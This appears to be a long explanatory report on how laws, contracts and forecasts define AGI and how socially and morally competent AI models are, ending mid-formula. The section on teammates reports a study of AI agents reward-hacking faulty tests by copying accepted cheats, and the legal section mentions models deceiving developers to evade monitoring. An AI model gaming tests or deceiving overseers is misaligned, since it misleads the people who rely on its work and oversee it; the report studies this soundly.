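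The Commission gives language a special place because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because, in the Commission's view, no other medium gives a model such a wide range of abilities. This is a short, explicit theory of intelligence. The caregivers Elansary and colleagues interviewed would partly share it, since those at all five sites counted communication as a sign of a smart child.

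The Act's stricter rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These have abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the comparison is with other machines and not with people. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A company can usually estimate the number by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on, and then by six:

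6 × 300 billion parameters × 10 trillion tokens = 1.8 × 10^25 operations

This model would be above the European threshold even if its training text were gibberish, because the formula doesn't include what the model learned. Lawmakers use computing power because more of it usually produces a more capable model. A company can also calculate it before anyone has tested the model. Neither fact establishes how well computing power predicts danger.

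A company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it is an exception, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold. In deciding, the Commission may consider how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how independently it acts and how many people use it. The ability to learn new tasks is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. The number of users is unrelated to intelligence, but it matters because a mistake by a widely used model affects more people.

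### Conduct in the Code of Practice

The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply with these rules. It names four risks that every signatory has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines manipulation as distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to individuals.

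Under the Code, companies must also consider a model's propensities when they look for sources of risk. The Code's examples include tendencies to deceive, make up facts, discriminate, perform unreliably and disregard legal duties that would bind a person in the same position. This list is closer to social responsibility than anything in CHC theory or OpenAI's charter. Propensities do not affect whether a model counts as general-purpose or crosses the threshold, but they do affect what the company must do once the model has crossed it.

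The AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has no capability threshold, so it applies to crude programs as well as advanced ones. A law can therefore require good conduct from AI without making such conduct part of a definition of intelligence.

### California, New York and Illinois

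California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The 300-billion-parameter model in the example above would fall below this threshold. SB 53 also has its own test of generality, which requires a frontier model to be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties and must publish a safety framework, so two identical models can be subject to different rules if their developers' revenues differ.

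The law addresses catastrophes in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by escaping its developer's or user's control, or by acting without meaningful human supervision. In the last case, it must have carried out a cyberattack or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. This comparison to human crimes applies a human standard to an AI's conduct, which almost none of the definitions of AGI do.

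SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents, including when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model's behaviour, and not just its ability, can therefore trigger a legal duty, but only after the model has misbehaved.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's definitions. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it also applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but gives them 72 hours to report critical incidents, while California allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law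 to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

| Law | What triggers it | Some of what follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Significant generality; as a guide, more than 10^23 operations and the ability to produce language, images or video | Technical documents and a copyright policy |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Ability on a par with the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 operations | Risk assessment, safeguards and incident reports |
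| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | A public safety framework and reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, with more than $500 million in revenue | A public safety framework and reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | Similar duties, with annual audits from 2028 |

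These laws and the company frameworks depend on each other. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act. In California, computing power and revenue determine which developers must publish a framework, and each developer describes its own thresholds for dangerous abilities. The state does not require developers to track persuasion, but the European Code names manipulation, so a company that signs it has less choice about what to track.

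### Does Washington define AGI?

The US federal government does not appear to have a settled legal definition of AGI, and no federal law seems to use AGI to trigger safeguards. Since at least 2020, federal law has defined artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That definition could include a simple program for approving loans.

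In September 2026, President Donald Trump made the vocabulary more confusing with an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the term's definition and use were still causing confusion on 6 December, and that some agencies still wrote "AI".

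AI developers usually use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. Trump told reporters that the new term was "much more accurate". An agency that follows the order may have to use the word for a program that sorts letters. Used this broadly, the word is useless as a threshold because it no longer separates the most capable systems from the rest.

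The administration has also made a voluntary agreement with AI companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six firms promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. These duties apply to organisations and do not require anyone to decide how intelligent a model is.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) calls for legislation instead, based on five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control of the general pace of development. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has begun to follow some of this voluntarily. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports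 that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up.

None of the five principles depends on AGI, but someone would have to decide when a model was "much stronger" than the last one. If the new model were better at mathematics but worse at telling users the truth, the answer would depend on which of these counted as strength. Mathematics is probably more relevant to a rule about AI research.

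### The contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, but for years OpenAI could in principle end some of those rights by achieving AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it. The reported test for AGI, $100 billion in profit, would have left less room for dispute because measuring profit doesn't require a theory of intelligence.

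In October 2025, the companies changed the procedure. The software developer Simon Willison, who has collected the clause's successive wordings, quotes the new terms, which required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* adds that some revenue sharing would also continue until verification. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before then, it had to stay within limits on computing power.

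The panel made it harder for one company to decide the matter in its own interest. It also made the choice of experts very important, because an economist might ask which jobs the system could do, a psychologist might ask for its scores on ten cognitive domains, and a philosopher might ask whether it could judge its own goals. The public statements did not include the contract's definition, so outsiders could not tell how much freedom the panel would have had.

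In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition and the procedure were unchanged. Revised terms in April appear to have ended the clause's main effect, because OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 regardless of its technological progress. The end date doesn't depend on a panel deciding that AGI has arrived.

### Where an idea of intelligence still comes in

Even thresholds that don't use the word "intelligence" can favour some abilities over others. OpenAI tracks only dangers that it can measure, and tests are easier to write for programming than for trustworthiness. Anthropic's threshold covers research in several fields, including energy, robotics and weapons, but for now the company tests only AI research. It says this is partly because AI is probably strongest there and partly because the other fields are harder to assess. It also fears that faster AI research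 would quickly bring on all the other dangers.

The tracked abilities resemble the skills that people at AI companies have in biology, chemistry, programming and research, but this doesn't necessarily mean the lists express those people's implicit theory of intelligence. A virus can kill people in Lusaka as well as in San Francisco, so a Zambian safety team would probably track biological weapons too, though it might disagree about what else belonged on the list.

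The people in the comparison also have academic expertise. Anthropic's "basic technical background" means something like an undergraduate science degree, and the well-resourced team in its threshold for new weapons has support from recent PhDs from leading universities. This is a reasonable choice for weapons, not a cultural bias, because the thresholds concern who could make one with a model's help. An adult who never went to school might have excellent judgement but be unable to run a laboratory.

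Manipulation has no standard qualification comparable to a science degree. A tester could compare a model with an advertising executive, a politician, a fraudster or a village elder who is good at ending quarrels, and each would set a different standard. The elder might persuade more people than the fraudster because neighbours who have known the elder for forty years have good reason to listen.

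## How socially and morally competent are current AI systems?

AI models now match or outperform people on most written tests of social understanding, and they can list most of the moral considerations a philosopher would see in a dilemma. They are less reliable when someone alters a familiar question, or when they have to act on what they know about other people. Knowing what is right also doesn't ensure that they will do it. For example, an AI agent that follows a rule when it works alone may break it after seeing a teammate do so.

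Companies release models faster than researchers can publish, so newer ones have replaced most of the models with published scores. Low scores may therefore understate what current systems can do. Differences in a model's scores across kinds of test are more informative, because the model's age alone does not explain them.

### False beliefs in stories

The usual test of theory of mind is a story about a false belief. A character puts an object away and leaves, someone else moves it, and the test-taker has to say where the character will look for it. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn gave such stories to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which reason at length before answering. All four got the basic version right. Only Grok made a mistake when asked what one character thought another believed.

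The models also did almost perfectly on stories about lies, jokes and misunderstandings. One story that both Claude and Grok got wrong ends with a father walking into a flour-covered kitchen and remarking how clean it is. Both models raised the possibility of sarcasm but answered that he had not noticed the flour.

Psychologists have used these stories for decades, so a model may have learned the answers from its training text. One way to check is to change a detail so that the correct answer reverses. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Tomer Ullman did this in 2023 with a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Someone who finds the bag would normally expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 failed to take this into account.

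De Haan and colleagues wrote 14 new stories with changes of this kind. On ten of them, the four models scored between 8.5 and 10 out of 10, while Claude with its reasoning switched off scored 7. On the other four stories, GPT-5 scored one point and the rest scored none. In one of these, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest, although the flower would be in plain view on top of the suitcase when he came back.

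The researchers think such changes are obvious only to someone who pictures the scene. Claude's written reasoning also suggests a simpler cause, since Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and gave the usual answer to one. The models have improved a lot since GPT-3.5, but a model with a perfect score on the standard stories may still get a story wrong when a detail makes the standard answer incorrect.

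### Acting on what others believe

Working out what someone believes is easier in a written question than during a project that lasts for weeks. The question comes with a story that describes who saw what, it makes clear that somebody's belief matters, and it has one correct answer. During the project, nobody announces that a colleague has misunderstood something, and a wrong guess about the colleague changes what happens next.

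In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to bring about a particular belief by moving objects and sending characters from room to room. To make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, for instance, a model could let him see her there, send him out and then move her. For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the same events had already happened and asked the models questions about it. The table shows how often five of the six models succeeded when the goal included a false belief.

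| Model | Answered every question correctly | Brought about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

GPT-5 would have ranked fourth on the questions alone, but it was easily the best at acting. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the questions but less than half as high as GPT-5 on acting. *DialToM* (2026) cites two other benchmarks with a similar result, in which leading models tracked people's mental states but failed to act on them.

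Forty people did the same tasks by dragging characters around a screen. They did worse than GPT-5 and about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. They were English speakers recruited through a website for paid research, and had to pass two easy versions first, so they were probably better at the task than the general public. Slater and colleagues report that people's results varied less than GPT-5's across settings such as a hospital and a wedding. On the false-belief goals, however, GPT-5's scores varied by only about four percentage points, a difference that chance could produce with 88 tasks per setting.

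The characters went wherever the model sent them and had no aims of their own, so even this task is much simpler than dealing with people. It also doesn't show when a model would choose to mislead someone, because the researchers set the goals.

### Knowing about emotions and comforting someone

In tests of emotional intelligence, test-takers judge what a person in a described situation is likely to feel or what would help. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six models that newer ones have since replaced, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81 per cent, against 56 per cent for the people in the original validation studies, who were Australian undergraduates, English-speaking students and staff at a university, and online workers.

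Some of the questions are on the internet, so the models may have seen them before. But memory is unlikely to explain all of their results, because ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, which people found about as hard as the originals.

The correct answers come from experts and from theories of emotion, which presumably appear in the models' training data. In one question, your boss complains that you neglected other work while finishing an important project. The scoring rules treat self-blame as an unhealthy reaction, so someone who thought "I should have been better organised" would apparently lose marks. People in Taiwan counted playing down one's own ability as part of intelligence, and some of them might consider the self-critical response wiser.

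Models rank differently in conversation than on test questions. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, compared nine models from 2025 on questions about emotions and in open-ended conversations with distressed users. GPT-5 came second on the questions in both Chinese and English, but last in Chinese conversation and second to last in English. The Chinese model Kimi K2 came seventh on the questions in Chinese and sixth in English, but second in Chinese conversation and first in English.

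In one conversation, a woman had cooked a candlelit anniversary dinner, but her husband came home late without a present, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. The Chinese model Doubao described the hurt she had not put into words. GPT-5 sympathised briefly and then offered several solutions to choose from. Some users would prefer that response, so part of GPT-5's low ranking reflects the raters' preferences about how to comfort someone.

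The nine models' rankings on the two parts of the test have a correlation of about −0.3 in each language, which is indistinguishable from no relationship with so few models. These results therefore give no evidence that a model with a high score for recognising emotions will give good emotional support. The two abilities may not go together in machines, even though both are called "emotional intelligence".

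### Bargaining and cooperation

In a game or a negotiation, the other side can respond. The most common game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player always scores higher by defecting in a single round, but two players who keep defecting end up with fewer points than two who keep cooperating.

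de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20 rounds against scripted partners and compared them with people from an earlier experiment. The partners differed in reputation, in how generously they played and in the facial expressions that they showed after each round. Claude 3.5 cooperated in 57 per cent of rounds and GPT-4o in 43 per cent. Like people, the models cooperated more with partners who were generous, had a good reputation or looked pleased when both sides cooperated.

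The models reacted to some of these cues much more uniformly than people did. For each cue, the researchers calculated an effect size between 0 and 1, the share of the variation in cooperation that the cue explains after setting the other cues aside. The partner's way of playing had an effect size of 0.96 for Claude 3.5, 0.72 for GPT-4o and 0.18 for people. Reputation had an effect size of 0.66 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for people. Part of this difference was inevitable, because repeated runs of one model resemble each other more than different people do.

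De Melo and colleagues then tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. In an easier game where cooperating was plainly best for both players, these models almost always cooperated, and did so more consistently than the older models. In the prisoner's dilemma, some kept cooperating to the end, while others systematically defected in the last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate. Defecting then is the best move for a player who only wants points, and waiting until then takes some understanding of the partner, but a business partner who behaved this way would be unreliable.

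*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of people and groups of models made about the same total gains from bargaining, but in different ways. The models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. Someone who looked only at the totals would have thought the two groups had the same bargaining skills.

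Small models from 2024 and 2025 had clearer weaknesses. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), several of them played sellers and often revealed the lowest price they would accept, against their instructions. People relied on listening and sympathetic questions in 30 per cent of negotiations, compared with fewer than 5 per cent for each model. One model, o4-mini, invented a rival offer 7 per cent of the time, but people also did this 3 per cent of the time.

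Live negotiation becomes a harder test as the opponents improve. *PieArena* (2026), which has models negotiate against each other in business school cases, argues that models are therefore less likely to outgrow it than a fixed set of questions. The drawback is that a model's score depends on its opponents.

### Moral advice and moral reasoning

The philosopher Joshua May told the UAB Reporter (2026) that recent studies have found that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, and even to that of the New York Times column "The Ethicist". These preferences show how persuasive or considerate the advice seems, but readers who cannot judge moral reasoning might also prefer the more fluent adviser.

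Researchers have therefore begun to assess the reasoning itself. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticize most tests for giving the model a scenario with the moral features already highlighted and then checking only its verdict. They assess whether a model can identify the morally relevant features, judge how much each one matters, explain how those features count for or against acting, reach a coherent judgement, and notice when it needs more information, such as a patient's wishes when it is advising a doctor.

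The largest test of this type, MoReBench, has 1,000 dilemmas, each with a marking scheme written by professional philosophers. Even strong models' answers typically covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of the points in these schemes. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this comparison was unfair because the philosophers were listing everything that might matter while the models were writing an answer. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write marking schemes too, Claude Opus 4.6's covered 89 per cent of the philosophers' points, GPT-5.4's 88 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 84 per cent.

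Zhu and Lazar also found that about 44 per cent of the philosophers' schemes broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Correcting this raised the models' original scores by an average of 18 points. They also found more than twice as many considerations unique to the models' schemes as considerations unique to the philosophers'.

These results are good evidence that models know what people consider morally relevant, but weaker evidence that they have good judgement. A very small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, covered 81 per cent of the philosophers' points, only slightly less than Gemini, although its answers scored just 54. Either such a small model already has nearly all the moral knowledge it needs, or writing a long list is an easy way to cover most of what someone else might say. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations and organising them into a sound answer are different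 tasks.

An AI model, GPT-5.4, also judged which considerations were unique to one side, and its own schemes came out best. A separate comparison of wording had to agree with its judgments, which limits any bias towards its own schemes but may not remove it.

### The right answer for the right reasons

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, including May, distinguish moral performance from moral competence in a 2026 *Nature* paper. A model performs well if it gives morally acceptable answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses the term "facsimile problem" for the danger that a model imitates moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it.

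Telling the two apart takes answers to several related questions. In May's examples, deceiving a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Suppose three models take the same short test.

| | A lie to a spouse on Monday | The same lie on Tuesday | A lie to hide a surprise party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Wrong | Wrong | Acceptable |
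| Model B | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Model C | Wrong | Acceptable | Acceptable |

All three models get the Monday question right. Only model A's answers change when something morally relevant changes and stay the same otherwise. Model B may have memorised that lying to a spouse is wrong, and model C seems to react to any new detail. Ullman's transparent bag similarly tests whether a model's answer follows from what the character can see.

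Irrelevant changes to a question can alter AI models' moral judgements. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' choices. They concluded that earlier findings about the moral views of AI models could not be upheld. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

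Haas and colleagues recommend testing models on questions they cannot have seen, in many versions that vary the wording, the format, and the relevant and irrelevant facts. One example involves artificial insemination that makes a father his own child's half-brother. A model that had merely learned to associate such family relationships with incest might condemn the case as incest, which it is not.

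The distinction matters in practice because a hospital that wants help allocating organs will face cases that were not in any test, and a model that responds to the relevant reasons is more likely to handle them well. A fair objection is that people also reach moral conclusions first and find reasons afterwards. But the method compares patterns of answers, so it does not require looking inside a mind, and researchers could give people the same sets of questions.

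May does not believe that current AI systems are morally competent, though future ones might be. Some disagreement about this arises because people use different standards for competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that current models are not competent if competence requires concern for others and a motive to act, as well as responding to relevant reasons. If responding to relevant reasons is enough, the question is still open, because thorough tests are only starting to appear.

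### How far the results travel

Haas and colleagues also note that moral norms differ between domains and cultures, and suggest a global effort to develop local tests of moral competence. These are needed because a model could respond consistently to the moral considerations that matter in Boston but overlook those that matter in Lusaka.

A model's answers could correlate closely with a country's survey answers even if the model were harsher about everything, because correlations ignore averages. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 study that found this sort of pattern, with high correlations between model and human moral judgements but substantial and stable biases. They also cite a 2026 study that found gaps between the range of values that people express and the range that models express. Even a model that matched a country's average exactly would leave out the disagreements within that country,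 such as those between Baganda villagers and teachers.

Language makes comparisons harder. Lv and colleagues wrote every question in both Chinese and English, and all nine models, including the American ones, scored higher in Chinese. It is unlikely that all nine understand emotions better in Chinese. The English version was probably harder, perhaps because some hints became less clear in it. The difference was largest for emotions that the speaker concealed. No model identified more than 38 per cent of these in English, while GPT-5 identified 58 per cent in Chinese.

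Rankings within each language are more informative. Doubao ranked first of the nine models in Chinese conversation but fifth in English, so a good conversational manner in one language does not necessarily carry over to another. By contrast, the models' scores for judging socially appropriate behaviour had little to do with which language they were better at overall. Lv and colleagues suggest this is because those questions concern norms that people recognise everywhere. If so, the questions cannot test whether a model knows local norms, such as how to greet an elder in a Tonga village.

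Models score lower on tests of norms in physical settings. Zhu and Lazar mention a benchmark of first-person videos on which models were far worse than people at understanding what was appropriate. The models in *NormAct* also broke most norms when the norms weren't mentioned. A model may therefore be able to state a rule but fail to notice when it applies.

### When a teammate cheats

These tests of ability can't show whether an AI will do the right thing when it is inconvenient. Vaid (2026) studied this directly in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent got a programming problem with several tests for its code, one of which was faulty. For instance, if the correct result was 5, the faulty test might require 6. The instructions said not to bypass the tests or write code to suit particular test inputs.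 An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the faulty test or by stopping to report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong result needed to pass.

Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record contained only honest work.

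The agents were evidently able to keep the rule, because the model and the rule were the same throughout and nearly all the agents kept it when they were alone. The cheating arguably even depended on a social skill, since socially competent people are good at working out from a colleague's experience what a group really tolerates. A Chewa parent would be unimpressed by a child who did this and then took a neighbour's mangoes, because social responsibility requires the child to keep to the rule even after learning that others get away with breaking it.

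The accepted cheat showed agents both that cheating was allowed and how to do it, and Vaid tried to separate the two effects. When agents working alone were told in one sentence that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and no such sentence. Permission was therefore enough to lead many agents to cheat. But when an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents that saw those cheats still copied the approach. They had learned how to pass the test, and nearly all of them had also seen the reviewer reject the method.

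One could object that the agents had conflicting instructions, because the rule forbade the cheat while the acceptance message implied that passing the tests was what mattered. An employee might reasonably wonder which one the boss meant. But the agents could have reported the fault, which would have satisfied the rule and told the boss about the conflict.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. When the record contained one accepted cheat, gpt-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9 to 86 per cent and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17 to 58 per cent. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain the gap between models, but warns against a general ranking, because another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

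The agents' behaviour also depended on what happened afterwards. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But when these networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents also helped, mainly if they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one that the system had accepted.

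All the tasks involved programming with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. No people took part, and psychologists have long known that people also break rules more often when they see others do it. The results therefore do not show that AI agents are less responsible than human programmers would be.

### What researchers measure well

The quality of the evidence depends on how recent the models are and on whom the researchers compared them with.

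| What the study measured | Newest models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| False-belief stories (de Haan and colleagues) | GPT-5 | Other models |
| Bringing about beliefs (Slater and colleagues) | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 English speakers online |
| Questions about emotions (Schlegel and colleagues) | DeepSeek V3, ChatGPT-o1 | Students, university staff and online workers |
| Emotional conversation (Lv and colleagues) | GPT-5, Kimi K2 | Other models |
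| Cooperation in a game (de Melo and colleagues) | Claude 4.6, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 | People in an earlier experiment |
| Listing moral considerations (Zhu and Lazar) | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | Professional philosophers |
| Keeping a rule in a team (Vaid) | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 | Other models |

Researchers are best at measuring social and moral skills that can be tested with a short text and an agreed answer, such as identifying what a character believes, what someone probably feels or which considerations bear on a dilemma. Higher scores on these tests would add little to what is already known. Researchers have less evidence about whether models weigh moral considerations well, and still less about how they handle norms that vary from place to place.

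The quality that Chewa parents care about most is the least measured. Serpell's team asked adults about children they had known for years, while Vaid's agents worked on short tasks for a few rounds. None of the studies in the table asked people who had worked with an AI agent for even a few months whether they would trust it with an errand.

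## How much do AGI forecasts depend on the definition?

Anyone who forecasts AGI first has to decide which abilities count, and a small change of wording can move the forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from autumn 2023. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116.

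### Every task or every occupation

Earlier rounds of the survey produced a similar gap, including the 2016 round that *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes.

| Survey | 50% chance of doing every task | 50% chance of doing every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The second date should not be much later than the first, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why it is, but they suggest several possible reasons. Before giving a date, the second group had considered four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and had named another that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have made automation seem harder. Only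 the first group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations.

The 69-year gap therefore reflects how people react to a question as well as what each definition requires. The answer format also had a large effect. Researchers asked to name the year in which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of doing every task chose a date 17 years away on average. When researchers were asked for probabilities for fixed years, their answers implied a date 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024) adds in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the published dates also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves.

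The wording made much less difference to forecasts of early arrival. The researchers gave machines a 10 per cent chance of doing every task by 2027 and the same chance of doing every occupation by 2037.

### What a panel has to agree on

Other surveys set different standards. A 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked when machines would collectively do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a panel of AI experts considered a stricter standard in April and May 2026. A single commercial system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI system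 slightly better than the median human accountant would meet the 2019 standard for accounting tasks but not the 2026 one.

The panel forecast when most of its members would agree that such a system existed, not when one would exist. The experts' median forecast was an 80 per cent chance of this happening before 2100, and their median date, if it did happen, was 2050. Someone who held both views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at only 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5). The panel's superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median date of 2047.

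Six months later, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. This can be consistent with a median forecast of 2050 for AGI, even though superintelligence is supposed to exceed AGI, because "might" can describe a small probability. The researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance at 10 per cent by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047, so a journalist could have written a headline about either year.

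### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a forecasting website, tries to avoid such confusion with checklists. It has a question about "weakly general" AI and a harder one about the first general AI system. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists the four tests used in the "weakly general" question.

| What it tests | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Convince judges in a typed chat that the human is the machine | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio |
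| Knowledge | 90% on multiple-choice questions that need everyday knowledge | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a large set of exam questions |
| Technical skill | Beat 75% of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school test | 90% on programming problems of the kind set in job interviews |
| Acting in an environment | Explore all 24 rooms of an old Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, with under 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from instructions |

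The biggest difference is that the stronger question includes the model car task, which requires a robot as well as cognitive ability. For a time, the median forecasts were 2027 for the weaker question and 2032 for the stronger one, so the harder requirements added about five years.

A single unmet test can delay the date on which a definition of AGI is met. The median Metaculus forecast for the weaker question was 18 October 2025 when someone opened a betting market on it, according to *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. That date passed, and in February 2026 the AI commentator Ethan Mollick said that models had met three of the four tests and only the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* remained, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). Mollick credited the three passes to three different models, and the question requires one system to pass every test, though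 newer models can probably pass all three. Few people who worry about AGI are concerned with whether a machine can finish the remaining game.

Precise criteria can also fail to match what people mean by AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a very small betting market, gave a 76 per cent chance that the first system to meet the stronger question's criteria would not deserve to be called AGI. Metaculus users have also argued over whether forecasters go by the written criteria or their own idea of AGI. If they go by their own idea, rewriting the criteria would hardly change the median forecast.

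The conversation tests are the only items on either list that involve dealing with people, and a system passes them by pretending to be human. This fits poorly with how Chewa parents understand intelligence.

### How METR measures progress

METR, which reviewed Anthropic's evidence on automated research, avoids the word AGI and measures how long a task an AI can do. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays experts to do each task and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the human time. In its simplest form the curve is:

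p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

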